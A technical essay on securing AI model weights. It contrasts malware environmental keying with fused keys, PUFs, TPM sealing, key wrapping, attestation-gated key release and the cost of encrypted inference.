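Environmental keying is fragile because the target's environment can change for ordinary reasons. If the owner of Gauss's target computer had removed the program or renamed its folder, the malware could no longer have derived the key. Replacing a disk changes the volume serial number, so a key derived from that number is lost too. Components that InvisiMole encrypted on one computer could not be decrypted on a replacement computer or in ESET's laboratory. The malware's author may never find out what went wrong, especially if the target has no internet connection.

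The author must also know the target well. Goodin thought it fair to assume that the attackers behind Gauss had studied their target for months or years, perhaps with another module of the same malware, which collected details of the programs and folders on infected machines. This preparation leaves traces that investigators can find. InvisiMole's operators avoided some of the preparation by encrypting on the victim's machine, but only after another group, Gamaredon, had broken into the network.

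Keys that are harder to guess also tend to limit how many computers the malware can run on. A key that depends on one unusual computer is hard to guess, but it works only there. To work across a whole company, the key must depend on something that all its computers share, which an analyst is more likely to know. Asghar and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on hiding malware, since any payload that runs on many machines within a short time will eventually run where an analyst can observe it. Making each guess slower hinders the analyst, but it also slows the malware's own search on the target.

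Encrypting a payload doesn't hide that it exists. Encrypted data looks random, and security software can treat a large random-looking block in a program as suspicious. Public interest in the Gauss malware came mainly from its encrypted payload.

MITRE advises defenders to stop the attacker's tools before decryption and watch for malicious behaviour afterwards, rather than try to block environmental keying. There is no standard set of values to protect, and a key that fails to match may spare a computer the attacker never meant to hit. MITRE suggests looking for a program that rapidly gathers details about the computer, uses them in a cryptographic operation and then starts running new code. A defender can notice that sequence without knowing the key, though on the intended target the payload may already be running by then.

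## Where a chip's own secret key comes from

Environmentally keyed malware relies on names and serial numbers, which exist so that people and programs can read them. A chip designer can instead create a number solely to serve as a secret, and lay out the circuits so that no software can read it.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open design for the security circuitry in data-centre chips. Each chip's keys come from a secret seed, which is separate from its 128-bit serial number. The serial number is as long as a strong key, but it isn't secret, because it appears in certificates that anyone checking the chip's identity can read.

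Identifiers are also poor evidence that hardware is genuine. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone asked whether their two H100 accelerators were counterfeit or refurbished, even though the device ID was correct. The reply recommended attestation, which depends on a secret inside the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, reproduces NIST guidance that describes network addresses as "shared known information". For accelerators that handle weights, the draft calls for cryptographic proof of identity based on a secret in the hardware.

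### Keys fused into the chip

A chip's fuses are tiny elements that the manufacturer can switch once and never switch back. AMD's *eFUSE Key* (2026) describes a block of 256 of them, enough for one 256-bit AES key. In outline, a fused key works like this:

1. During manufacture, a random number generator produces the key.
2. Factory equipment or the chip itself writes the key into the fuses. Switching a few more fuses disables reading and rewriting.
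3. Each time the chip starts, its circuits pass the key to an encryption engine.
4. Software can ask the engine to encrypt, decrypt or sign something, but the engine never outputs the key.

The key is permanent once it is written into the chip's fuses. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, the manual for an open-source security chip, warns that writing to the same fuse memory twice may damage it, so the hardware blocks any second attempt.

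NVIDIA has published few details of how the H100 gets its secret key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the software and the chip. They conclude that NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each H100, and that only one small security processor on the chip can access it. The H100 signs with this key to prove which chip it is. The signature gives a key broker a reason to trust the chip with a separate key that decrypts the weights.

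The source of a fused key's random number determines who else could know the key. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that Apple's chips, starting with the A9, generate their own root key in an isolated security processor, which writes it to the fuses. The key never leaves the chip, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can keep a copy.

Intel uses two root keys for SGX, the TEE in some of its processors. According to *Key Derivation*, a third-party guide to SGX, Intel generates the provisioning key in a secure offline facility and keeps every such key in a database so that it can recognise its own processors later. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* also says that Intel knows this key. Intel should not know the other root key, which SGX uses to encrypt stored data, but the sources differ on why. *Key Derivation* says this key is generated inside the processor. Intel's support page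 says that the company removes all traces of the key from its systems after burning it into the fuses. That is a weaker assurance, because somebody could have copied the key before Intel deleted it. A customer can't confirm either account by examining a finished processor.

Some fused keys are shared by design. All Apple devices with the same model of chip have a common group key alongside their individual ones, and some AMD chips can store a key encrypted under a "family key". A shared key lets the manufacturer encrypt a file once for every chip of a given model. But it ties the file only to that model of chip, and anyone who extracts the key from one chip can decrypt the file anywhere, so the individual key is the useful one for encrypting weights.

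If the chip fails, its key is lost. Apple says, for example, that moving a device's internal storage to another device makes the files inaccessible. Anyone who encrypts data under a fused key therefore needs another copy of the data, or of whatever key protects it.

Changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, leaves the fused key as it was. Many designs, however, don't use the fused key directly. They combine it with a measurement of the firmware, as Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes for a widely used scheme:

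derived secret = HMAC(device secret, measurement)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, so nobody can compute the result from the measurement alone. If someone alters the firmware, the measurement changes and the chip computes a different secret. Caliptra repeats this step as the chip starts. The first program's secret depends on that program's hash and on whether debugging features are on, and the next program's secret depends on the first program's secret. Each program passes on the new secret but not its own, so a compromised later program can't recover the earlier secrets.

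This is very close to environmental keying, but the calculation starts from a random secret, so knowing exactly which firmware the owner approved doesn't help an attacker find the key. As with the malware, the drawback is that a legitimate change also produces a different key. Before updating the firmware, the owner has to decrypt anything that depends on the old derived key and encrypt it again under the new one, or keep a copy elsewhere.

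### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, produces a key without storing one. Chips made from the same design are never quite identical. A particular circuit may run slightly faster than its neighbour in one chip and slightly slower in another. A PUF turns many such differences into bits, and the pattern is different in every chip.

Heat, voltage or age can reverse the smallest differences, so the chip never reads exactly the same pattern twice. A key with a single wrong bit can't decrypt anything, so the chip corrects the errors with "helper data", which it records when the owner first sets it up.

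A toy version uses three raw bits to make one bit of the key:

1. At setup the chip reads 1, 0, 0. It takes the first bit, 1, as the key bit, and stores a note that the other two bits differ from it.
2. On a hot day the middle bit flips, and the chip reads 1, 1, 0.
3. Following the note, the chip inverts the last two bits and gets 1, 0, 1.
4. The majority is 1, so the chip recovers the right key bit.

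Someone who reads the note learns that the original bits were either 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1, but not which. If the raw bits are truly random, the key bit is as hard to guess as before. However, the chip has to start with many more raw bits than the key needs. Real PUFs use more efficient codes on the same principle. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC PUF Helper Data* (2022) says the key will stay the same across the chip's whole guaranteed range of temperature and voltage, for the life of the part. The helper data takes up 1,544 bytes, according to AMD's *puf_file* (2025).

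A PUF is the hardware method most like environmental keying, because it derives a key from the machine's own properties. Its helper data serves the same purpose as secret sharing in Riordan and Schneier's scheme. An analyst can collect the folder names that environmental keying can use, but nobody has a list of the microscopic differences in a chip, and the chip's software can't read them out.

Nobody chooses a PUF's key, so the factory has no record of it that could leak. Xilinx (2021), a chipmaker now owned by AMD, states that nobody, including the user, can read the key. The owner still has to trust the manufacturer's circuit design, which could contain a hidden way to read the key.

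If the chip fails, the key is lost. A working chip also can't regenerate its key if someone erases the helper data, so the owner should back up that data. New firmware doesn't affect the silicon, so the key stays the same. This makes updates easy, but it also means the key alone doesn't protect against altered software on the right chip. AMD's *Using the PUF* (2025) requires the chip to check a digital signature on its startup software whenever it uses a PUF key.

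### Keys sealed by a Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security component found in most servers and PCs, often as a separate chip on the motherboard. It can lock a key so that only the right machine running the right software can get it back. The word for this is sealing, and it takes four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and sends the hash to the TPM.
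2. The TPM adds each hash to a register by computing new value = H(old value, hash). Software can't set the register directly, so its final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order.
3. The owner gives the TPM a key and the register values that the approved software should produce. The TPM encrypts the key, ties it to those values, and returns a sealed package that can sit on an ordinary disk.
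4. At a later start, software hands the package back. The TPM outputs the key only if its registers hold the required values.

Here the software's measurement is a condition for getting the key, but the key isn't computed from it. Much malware also checks conditions, but it uses ordinary "if" tests, which analysts can read or remove. A TPM does the test inside separate hardware, and the encrypted package can't be decrypted without that hardware. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, an Intel paper on SGX, describes a similar facility within the processor. A program in the TEE can store a secret outside the TEE in a form that only the same program can unseal.

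The owner, or whoever else created the key, knows it before sealing. The approved software also gets it once it is unsealed, a serious difference from a fused key that never leaves its engine. An ordinary server's TPM releases the key to the host, so an intruder who takes control of the host's software after a clean start (position 2) can copy it from memory. The registers record which programs the machine loaded, and they don't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in one of them.

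If the TPM fails, nobody can open the packages it sealed. A firmware update has the same effect if the owner hasn't prepared for it, because the new firmware has a different hash. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can rely on a TPM in this way, so users may have to type in a recovery key after such an update. An administrator can avoid this by resealing the key to the values expected after the update. A looser rule accepts any software that a named party has signed. This makes updates easier, but it admits old, flawed versions with a valid signature unless the rule excludes them.

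### One model on 10,000 accelerators

A company can use the same encrypted model across a fleet even though every chip has a different secret. It encrypts the weights once under a random data key, then encrypts that small key separately for each chip, which is known as wrapping the key. Xilinx uses this method for startup software. It calls the owner's key red while it is unencrypted, and a "black key" once the chip has encrypted it under its PUF key. AMD notes that the resulting package works only on the board that produced the helper data.

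Suppose a company has a two-terabyte model and 10,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, like the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested. Each copy of the model needs at least 25 accelerators, so the fleet could run up to 400 copies. If the company encrypted each chip's share of the weights directly under that chip's secret, it would have to store 10,000 different files, totalling 800 terabytes. With wrapping, it stores much less. The table assumes a 256-bit data key and a standard wrapping method that adds eight bytes.

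| What the company stores | Size |
|---|---|
| The weights, encrypted under the data key | 2 terabytes |
| 10,000 wrapped copies of the data key, 40 bytes each | 400 kilobytes |
| Helper data for 10,000 chips, if they use PUFs like AMD's | about 15 megabytes |
| A backup of the data key, kept away from the servers | 32 bytes |

How the company makes the wrapped copies depends on the chips. If a chip's secret is an ordinary symmetric key, only that chip can do the wrapping, so the company has to deliver the data key to it safely first. InvisiMole's operators similarly encrypted their components on each victim's own computer. If the chip can use its secret to produce a public and private key pair, the company can wrap the data key centrally with the public key, and only the chip can unwrap it. The company must check that the public key belongs to an approved chip, or it could wrap the data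 key for an impostor.

When one accelerator breaks, the company checks the identity of its replacement, wraps the data key for it and adds a new 40-byte record. The company needs a backup of the data key to do this, because the broken chip can no longer unwrap its own copy. The encrypted weights and the other 9,999 records stay as they are.

A stolen chip is a harder case because deleting its record from the company's servers may not cut off its access to the key. If the thief kept copies of the record and the encrypted weights, they can still have the chip unwrap the key. This is one reason to make chips request the key from a broker each time.

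The data key is the weak point because all 10,000 wrapped copies contain the same one. An attacker who extracts it from a single accelerator can then decrypt every file encrypted under it, including files stolen years earlier, without an authorised chip. Wrapping the same key again under new chip secrets would not prevent this.

The company can encrypt the weights again under a new data key. Xilinx's *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design* recommends changing keys because it exposes less data under each one. That works well for data that keeps changing, and it would stop a thief who had the old data key but hadn't yet copied the weights. It doesn't protect an encrypted copy that has already been taken, because the old key still opens that copy and the weights haven't changed. If each data centre had its own data key, one leaked key would open only that centre's files, but those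 files contain the whole model.

Wrapping removes the malware author's trade-off between a key that is hard to guess and one that works on many computers. An AI company can give 10,000 chips access to one file while keeping each chip's secret random and unique. But all those chips can unwrap the same data key, so each additional chip is another place the key could leak from.

### What the owner takes on trust

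Guessing is the main weakness of environmental keying, but it is impractical if the chips' secrets are random. A thief who has the encrypted weights, all 10,000 wrapped keys and every chip's serial number still faces 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each chip. Faulty manufacturing could make guessing practical again. A weak random number generator might produce only a few million different keys, and a customer would see nothing wrong because each key would still be 256 bits long. CHIPS Alliance warns chipmakers to consider whether factory equipment could put the same seed into several devices.

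If a chip has no flaws, its security still depends on who had access to its secret seed before the owner did. Under Caliptra, the chip can generate the seed, an outside machine can supply it, or the chip can combine its own random number with one from the factory. If the two numbers are combined properly, the seed is protected as long as either number stays secret. An attacker in the supply chain could also impersonate the chip without access to the seed, by sending the manufacturer a false request for an identity certificate. The manufacturer would then vouch for a key that the attacker holds.

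Caliptra gives the owner a partial remedy called field entropy. When a new chip arrives, the owner can have it write up to 32 bytes of additional secret data into spare fuses. The chip mixes these with its factory seed to compute a new identity, which the owner records and then relies on. A spy who copied the seed at the factory can't compute the new identity. But the owner has to record the new identity over a connection the spy can't tamper with, because at that point the spy can still use the stolen seed to forge a convincing reply. Field entropy also doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses later, for instance while the chip is away for repair, and the owner can fill the spare fuses only once.

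Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They ask manufacturers to use anti-tamper measures from design to integration. They also recommend that AI companies inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-ray imaging and electrical testing.

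## Releasing the weight key only to attested hardware

A chip that has its own wrapped copy of the data key can unwrap it at any time, even after theft. With a key broker, the machine uses its built-in secret only to prove what it is, and the broker decides whether to send the key each time the machine starts.

### One release from start to finish

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a release on a customer's own servers. Beforehand, the model's owner builds and signs a software image, encrypts the weights, and gives the broker the key together with a policy that lists the conditions for releasing it. The operator of the servers launches the image as a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a TEE on the CPU. The exchange then has six steps:

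1. A verifier, which checks evidence for the broker, sends the virtual machine a challenge containing a fresh random number.
2. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the accelerator, including a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded. The evidence also contains the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
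4. The broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier found.
5. The broker sends the key over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

The random number prevents replay. Without a fresh number in each challenge, an attacker could record a server's evidence, alter the server, and then send the old recording to get the key.

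The signatures prevent an attacker from forging evidence. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hardware produces them. Intel's TDX turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE, and the processor reports what the virtual machine loaded at start-up. A separate TEE on the same host signs the report with a key that traces back to an Intel certificate. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 accelerators generate an attestation key when they start and sign its public half with the identity key inside the chip. They then use the attestation key to sign a report on their own state.

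The verifier follows the chain of certificates to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real chip and not a software imitation. It also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked. An attacker on the network could answer this check with an old reply from before the revocation, so NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a field that shows whether the reply carried the random number sent with the request.

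To detect altered firmware, the verifier compares the accelerator's measurements with signed reference values published by NVIDIA, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. The verifier also has to check whether a TDX virtual machine is in debug mode, because the host can then read the machine's memory even if it is running exactly the approved software.

The verifier needs evidence from both processors because an accelerator's report doesn't show which program on the CPU is sending it work. Intel documents an arrangement with two independent verifiers, one run by Intel and one by NVIDIA. Even with two separate approvals, an attacker might combine good CPU evidence from one machine with good accelerator evidence from another. To prevent this, the broker should release secrets only if the verifier has established that the CPU, the virtual machine and every attached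 accelerator belong together and all pass its checks, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

That result holds only for the moment when the machine produced the evidence. Kostal and colleagues therefore require the operator to block later changes, such as plugging in another accelerator. They also assume that accelerators don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. This significantly restricts the largest models, which have to pass intermediate results among dozens of accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also exclude the security of these links from their paper.

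### Sending the key to the machine that asked

An attacker with an ordinary computer could try to relay another machine's evidence. They request a challenge from the broker, pass it to a genuine approved server, and return that server's evidence as their own. The evidence is fresh, the signatures are valid and the measurements match, so all the checks above succeed.

The defence is to tie the broker's answer to the machine that produced the evidence. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, it works as follows:

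1. The program in the TEE generates a temporary pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
2. The hardware includes the public key in the evidence that it signs.
3. The broker checks the evidence and encrypts the data key with that public key.
4. The program in the TEE decrypts the data key with its private key.

An attacker who relays the exchange receives a data key that only the genuine server can decrypt. If they replace the public key with their own, the signature no longer matches. The protection fails if the attacker has extracted an attestation key from a real chip, because they can then sign evidence for any public key they choose.

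The broker also has to know which program on the server is requesting the key. An attestation usually covers what a virtual machine loaded at launch, but operators often start more programs inside it later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by a company that sells such systems, gives the example of two programs on one server with identical attestations. If the broker checked only the launch measurements, either program could fetch the other's secrets. The company solves this by adding an identifier for the program to the signed evidence.

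Schambach and colleagues point out that Kubernetes administrators can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. So their system releases keys to an attested application instead of to the whole virtual machine. A component of the operating system measures the running application and signs the result, which the broker checks against the policy before it sends the key. The researchers also disable the operating system's functions for copying memory to a file, which an administrator could otherwise use to take the key from the application.

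### Where the weights are decrypted

Pattern Labs, which has since changed its name to Irregular, and Anthropic describe three ways to get the weights onto an accelerator.

| Design | Where the weights are first decrypted | What crosses the link from CPU to accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator TEE only | Accelerator | The weights as stored, still encrypted |
| CPU TEE and accelerator TEE | CPU | Weights encrypted again for the accelerator |
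| CPU TEE with a bridge | CPU | Unencrypted weights |

In the first design, only the accelerator can get the key. It either generates the key itself or obtains it from a broker that checks the accelerator's own attestation. The programs on the CPU pass along encrypted data they can't read, so they don't need a TEE. This leaves the least software to trust, but the accelerator has to manage the keys and decrypt the stored weights itself.

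The second design suits accelerators that can set up an encrypted connection with the CPU but expect the CPU to supply the data. A program in the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the accelerator, and puts them in memory that both can access. The accelerator copies them into its own protected memory and decrypts them there. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 work this way in the system that Schambach and colleagues describe. The CPU and the accelerator agree on the shared key when they connect, and encrypt all traffic between them with 256-bit AES. Because the weights are unencrypted in two places, an attacker who breaks either TEE can read them.

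The bridge is for accelerators without their own TEE. One version uses features of the CPU, or of the software that manages virtual machines, to let only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. For example, the system can reserve certain processor cores for the TEE and block all others from reaching the accelerator. The other version treats an entire virtual machine, including the attached accelerator, as the TEE. This is simpler, but it lets attackers also look for flaws in a whole operating system.

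Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the bridge is "not airtight", because the weights travel unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator. The bridge also relies on protections in the accelerator, such as encrypted or isolated memory and a way to disable debugging. An owner might use it against a curious cloud administrator (position 2), but it gives weak protection against somebody who can attach equipment to the server (position 3).

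### Preparing the model and placing the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the work before deployment "model provisioning". After training, the owner encrypts the model's weights and architecture. The encrypted files can go into ordinary cloud storage, which needs less protection than the TEE. The owner places the key, or a second key that unwraps it, in a key management service and sets the policy for its use.

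Every cipher limits how much data one key can safely encrypt, and an owner who encrypts many models, or the same weights repeatedly, may reach that limit. Each encryption operation can also have its own limit. AES-GCM, one of the algorithms that Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes at a time, so a two-terabyte model must be split into at least 30 pieces and each encrypted separately.

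The owner can put the key service in one of three places. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient, and it may already be able to check attestations from that provider's machines. But anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account or compromises the provider can change the policy and decrypt the weights.

If the owner runs the key service on their own machine, compromising the cloud account is no longer enough to get the key. But the owner then has to build a secure service, protect its connection to the cloud, and write code that validates attestations correctly. If that code doesn't check signatures properly, the service may release the key to malicious software that presents forged evidence.

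The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE itself, so that the key originates there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the top two of RAND's security levels as effectively requiring this. It's awkward to build, because some virtual-machine TEEs have no permanent storage and no reproducible source of secret random numbers. One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and holds the key in its encrypted memory. If it stops, the key is lost unless another TEE has a copy.

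For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an approved machine needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who has gained permission to use the service would then have to wait until it was connected. They also recommend logging every use of the service so that the owner can trace improper use.

Finally, the owner has to deal with the unencrypted weights left over from training. They can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready. More ambitiously, they can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE, so that even the owner never has direct access to the weights. Both approaches make it more important not to lose the key, because the encrypted copy may be the only one left.

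### What approved software can still do

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it is safe. The program has to hold unencrypted weights to run the model, and the broker cannot control what the program does with them. If the approved program can save the model to an unencrypted file, anyone permitted to use that function can do so once the key has arrived.

A flaw that lets an attacker run commands in the software has the same effect. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the problems its design doesn't protect against, along with dishonest or compromised administrators of the key service, side channels and physical attack. The owner therefore has to remove ways of exporting the weights before approving the image. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, remote login is switched off in the image and the most privileged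 user has no command line. The operator must register the image's hash before the broker will release a production key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, general program that only loads and runs models, so that it can serve many models and needs few updates. The program must contain no secrets, because outsiders can reverse-engineer it. Its source code can therefore be published for the model's owner, the cloud provider and the users to inspect.

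Someone could alter the program while building it, and reading the source code wouldn't reveal the change. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical program. Each party builds the program separately and compares the result with the published version. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise starting from an empty image and adding only the necessary libraries, since a flaw in any library could expose the weights.

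### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for key release. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that it is meant for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. A contract may forbid the customer from copying the weights, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing this. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

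The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and contains the policy for unlocking them. In Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the policy. The policy lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and states what evidence the hardware must supply. It can require evidence from the accelerator as well as the CPU.

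The broker stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance and ignores any other manifest that arrives with a request. Checking signatures alone would not be enough, because an attacker could write a manifest that accepts their own software and sign it with two keys of their own.

The release itself follows the protocol described above, including the single-use challenge and the temporary public key in the signed evidence.

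Permission under the manifest also expires. The software must renew it at preset intervals, and if it fails to, the specification requires it to stop serving the model and wipe its key. An owner can therefore cut off a customer by refusing the next renewal, without access to the customer's servers.

This works only if the approved software enforces the rule. The owner has to connect the renewal check to the part of the program that answers requests, and the program needs a clock that the customer can't delay. Wiping the key is also difficult. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory, where other copies may remain. Erasing the key also leaves the decrypted weights in HBM until the software clears or overwrites them.

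Only some of OPAQUE's published test results concern hardware. According to Pogorelec, the company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs suggest that the protocol works with real attestations from several manufacturers. The matching files are evidence that the build is reproducible, but they don't show whether the software is secure.

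The public demonstration doesn't use a TEE. It runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one, which was not on the approved list. This confirms that the code compares measurements correctly. The demonstration doesn't load any weights or test the encryption of the key for a particular machine.

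OPAQUE also supplies 91 conformance tests in four levels, and its own software passes all of them. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the rules for software that already holds a key, and records of models derived from other models. The tests use synthetic certificates for CPU evidence and skip cryptographic verification of accelerator evidence. Siddique calls the result a self-test rather than independent certification. A developer relying on the manifest still has to test it on the machines that will run the model.

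### Refusing a machine later

An environmental key can be used without anyone's permission. After encrypting the payload, the malware's author can't exclude a machine and won't know if an analyst in a laboratory is trying millions of folder names to find the key.

With key release, the broker can record each request and block a suspicious sender. The owner can also change the conditions later. When they update the software, they add the new version's measurement to the policy without re-encrypting the weights.

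The owner also has to remove old measurements from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave", in which the attacker launches a retired version of the approved software that has a known flaw. If its measurement is still on the list, the broker sends the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to take it. Removing the measurement prevents this, and revoking a chip's certificate prevents future releases to that chip. Neither affects a machine that already has the key, which is why renewal is useful. If someone has already copied the data key or the decrypted weights out of the TEE, refusing later requests can't undo that.

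Because the broker can refuse a server, legitimate servers must be able to reach it to keep running. If renewal is due every hour, a machine the owner no longer trusts should stop within an hour, but an outage longer than that will also stop every legitimate server. Less frequent renewal tolerates longer outages but gives a thief more time. Checking an accelerator normally requires NVIDIA's online services as well. For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers a local store of reference measurements and revocation data, but new revocations take effect there only after someone updates the store. Confidential computing doesn't prevent the server operator from blocking the connection or switching the machines off.

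The broker's operator must also be trustworthy. An operator who can read the data key can decrypt a copy of the encrypted weights on any computer, without an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this risk exists whenever someone other than the model's owner controls the key service and only software rules protect the key. NVIDIA's example puts the key service on the customer's premises, so it matters a great deal who administers it. Schambach and colleagues run the broker inside a TEE, and users can check its attestation before giving it a key. That reduces the need to trust the operator, but an attacker who breaks the TEE may get the data key for the whole fleet.

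## Decrypting weights without slowing the model

After the broker releases the data key, the machine has to decrypt the model. Malware decrypts a small payload once and runs it, but a large model can take up terabytes, and the accelerators reread many of its weights for every token they generate. A designer can decrypt the weights once, while loading them, or keep them encrypted in memory and decrypt each piece whenever the accelerator reads it. Decrypting once takes much less computation, but it leaves unencrypted weights in memory for as long as the model runs.

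### Once at loading, or at every read

Suppose a machine has eight accelerators, each with its own link to the CPU, and each link carries 50 gigabytes of encrypted data a second. Together the links carry 400 gigabytes a second, so a terabyte of weights loads in 2.5 seconds.

Today's links reach that speed only without encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a rate of 51.6 gigabytes a second for an unencrypted B200 GPU. Encryption reduced this to about 10 in one test and 3.5 in another. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests of the newer B300. The best encrypted rate was 15 gigabytes a second, and the method that is normally fastest fell from 55.7 to between 4 and 11 with encryption.

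| Rate per link | Time to load one terabyte over eight links |
|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unencrypted | 2.4 seconds |
| 15 GB/s, encrypted | 8.3 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, encrypted | 12.5 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s, encrypted | 36 seconds |

These times assume that all eight links can run at full speed together. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each accelerator. Extra threads didn't help, and sixteen of them halved the speed, so encrypting faster requires more accelerators.

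The CPU also has to decrypt the stored file before it encrypts the weights again for the link. One core of the processor in that test can decrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes a second, so it would need at least 72 seconds for a terabyte. Sixteen cores would need under five seconds if the disks could supply the file that fast. Even a minute's delay matters little for a model that then runs for days.

Decrypting the weights at every read takes far more computing power. A model generates text in steps, and each step usually produces one token for each of many users. If a machine reads 100 gigabytes of weights per step and takes 50 steps a second, it has to decrypt 5 terabytes a second, which would take about 360 such CPU cores. Keeping the weights in the CPU's memory and sending them over the encrypted links at each step would also be too slow. At 10 gigabytes a second per link, one step would take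 1.25 seconds instead of 0.02 seconds.

Accelerators can read their own memory much faster than this example requires. VentureBeat puts the speed of HBM at about 8 terabytes a second for each Blackwell accelerator and about 22 for each of NVIDIA's newer Rubin accelerators. NVIDIA lists a combined 800 petabytes a second for an installation of 40,000 Rubin accelerators, or 20 terabytes a second each. A designer would need encryption circuits that match those speeds to decrypt at every read without slowing the chip.

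### Where the weights are unencrypted

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators decrypt the weights when they are loaded. In confidential computing (CC) mode, the CPU passes the weights to the accelerator through the shared memory described earlier. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls this memory a "bounce buffer". Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer, so it holds only encrypted data.

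| Stage | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Disk or cloud storage | Encrypted under the data key |
| Inside the CPU | Unencrypted while the program handles them |
| The virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted by the CPU under a temporary key |
| Bounce buffer and link to the accelerator | Encrypted under a key that the CPU and accelerator share |
| HBM | Unencrypted on Hopper, and probably on the B200 and B300 |
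| The accelerator's caches and arithmetic units | Unencrypted |

Recent papers disagree about whether data in HBM is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. In *CLOAKLM*, a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in memory, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write that Hopper and Blackwell accelerators control access to HBM but don't encrypt its contents. Verma and Drean also describe HBM as unencrypted.

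GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, do not encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100's designers left it unencrypted because it sits inside the chip package, where they considered it safe from common tools for physical attack. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100 closely, also state that code and data must be in plaintext in its memory while the GPU works on them.

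For Blackwell, memory encryption depends on the product. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but does not say this when describing the B200's confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, but not of HBM itself. They also mention keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may or may not mean that HBM is encrypted.

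The HBM on the B200 and B300 is probably unencrypted. The omission in NVIDIA's documents doesn't prove this, but the contrast with the RTX PRO 6000 and Verma and Drean's direct statement both support it. Asad and Grunseid's contrary remark is weak evidence because they measured only speed and took the security guarantees as given.

NVIDIA's product description, *Confidential AI Solutions*, says that Rubin "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encryption or isolation.

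Isolation means that the hardware blocks access. In confidential mode, an H100 prevents the CPU and other accelerators from reading the protected part of its memory. Only its copying engines can move data out, and they encrypt it first. This is meant to stop an attacker who controls the host software (position 2), even though the weights are in plaintext in that memory. An attacker with physical possession of the machine (position 3) could in principle read the memory directly, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to prevent that.

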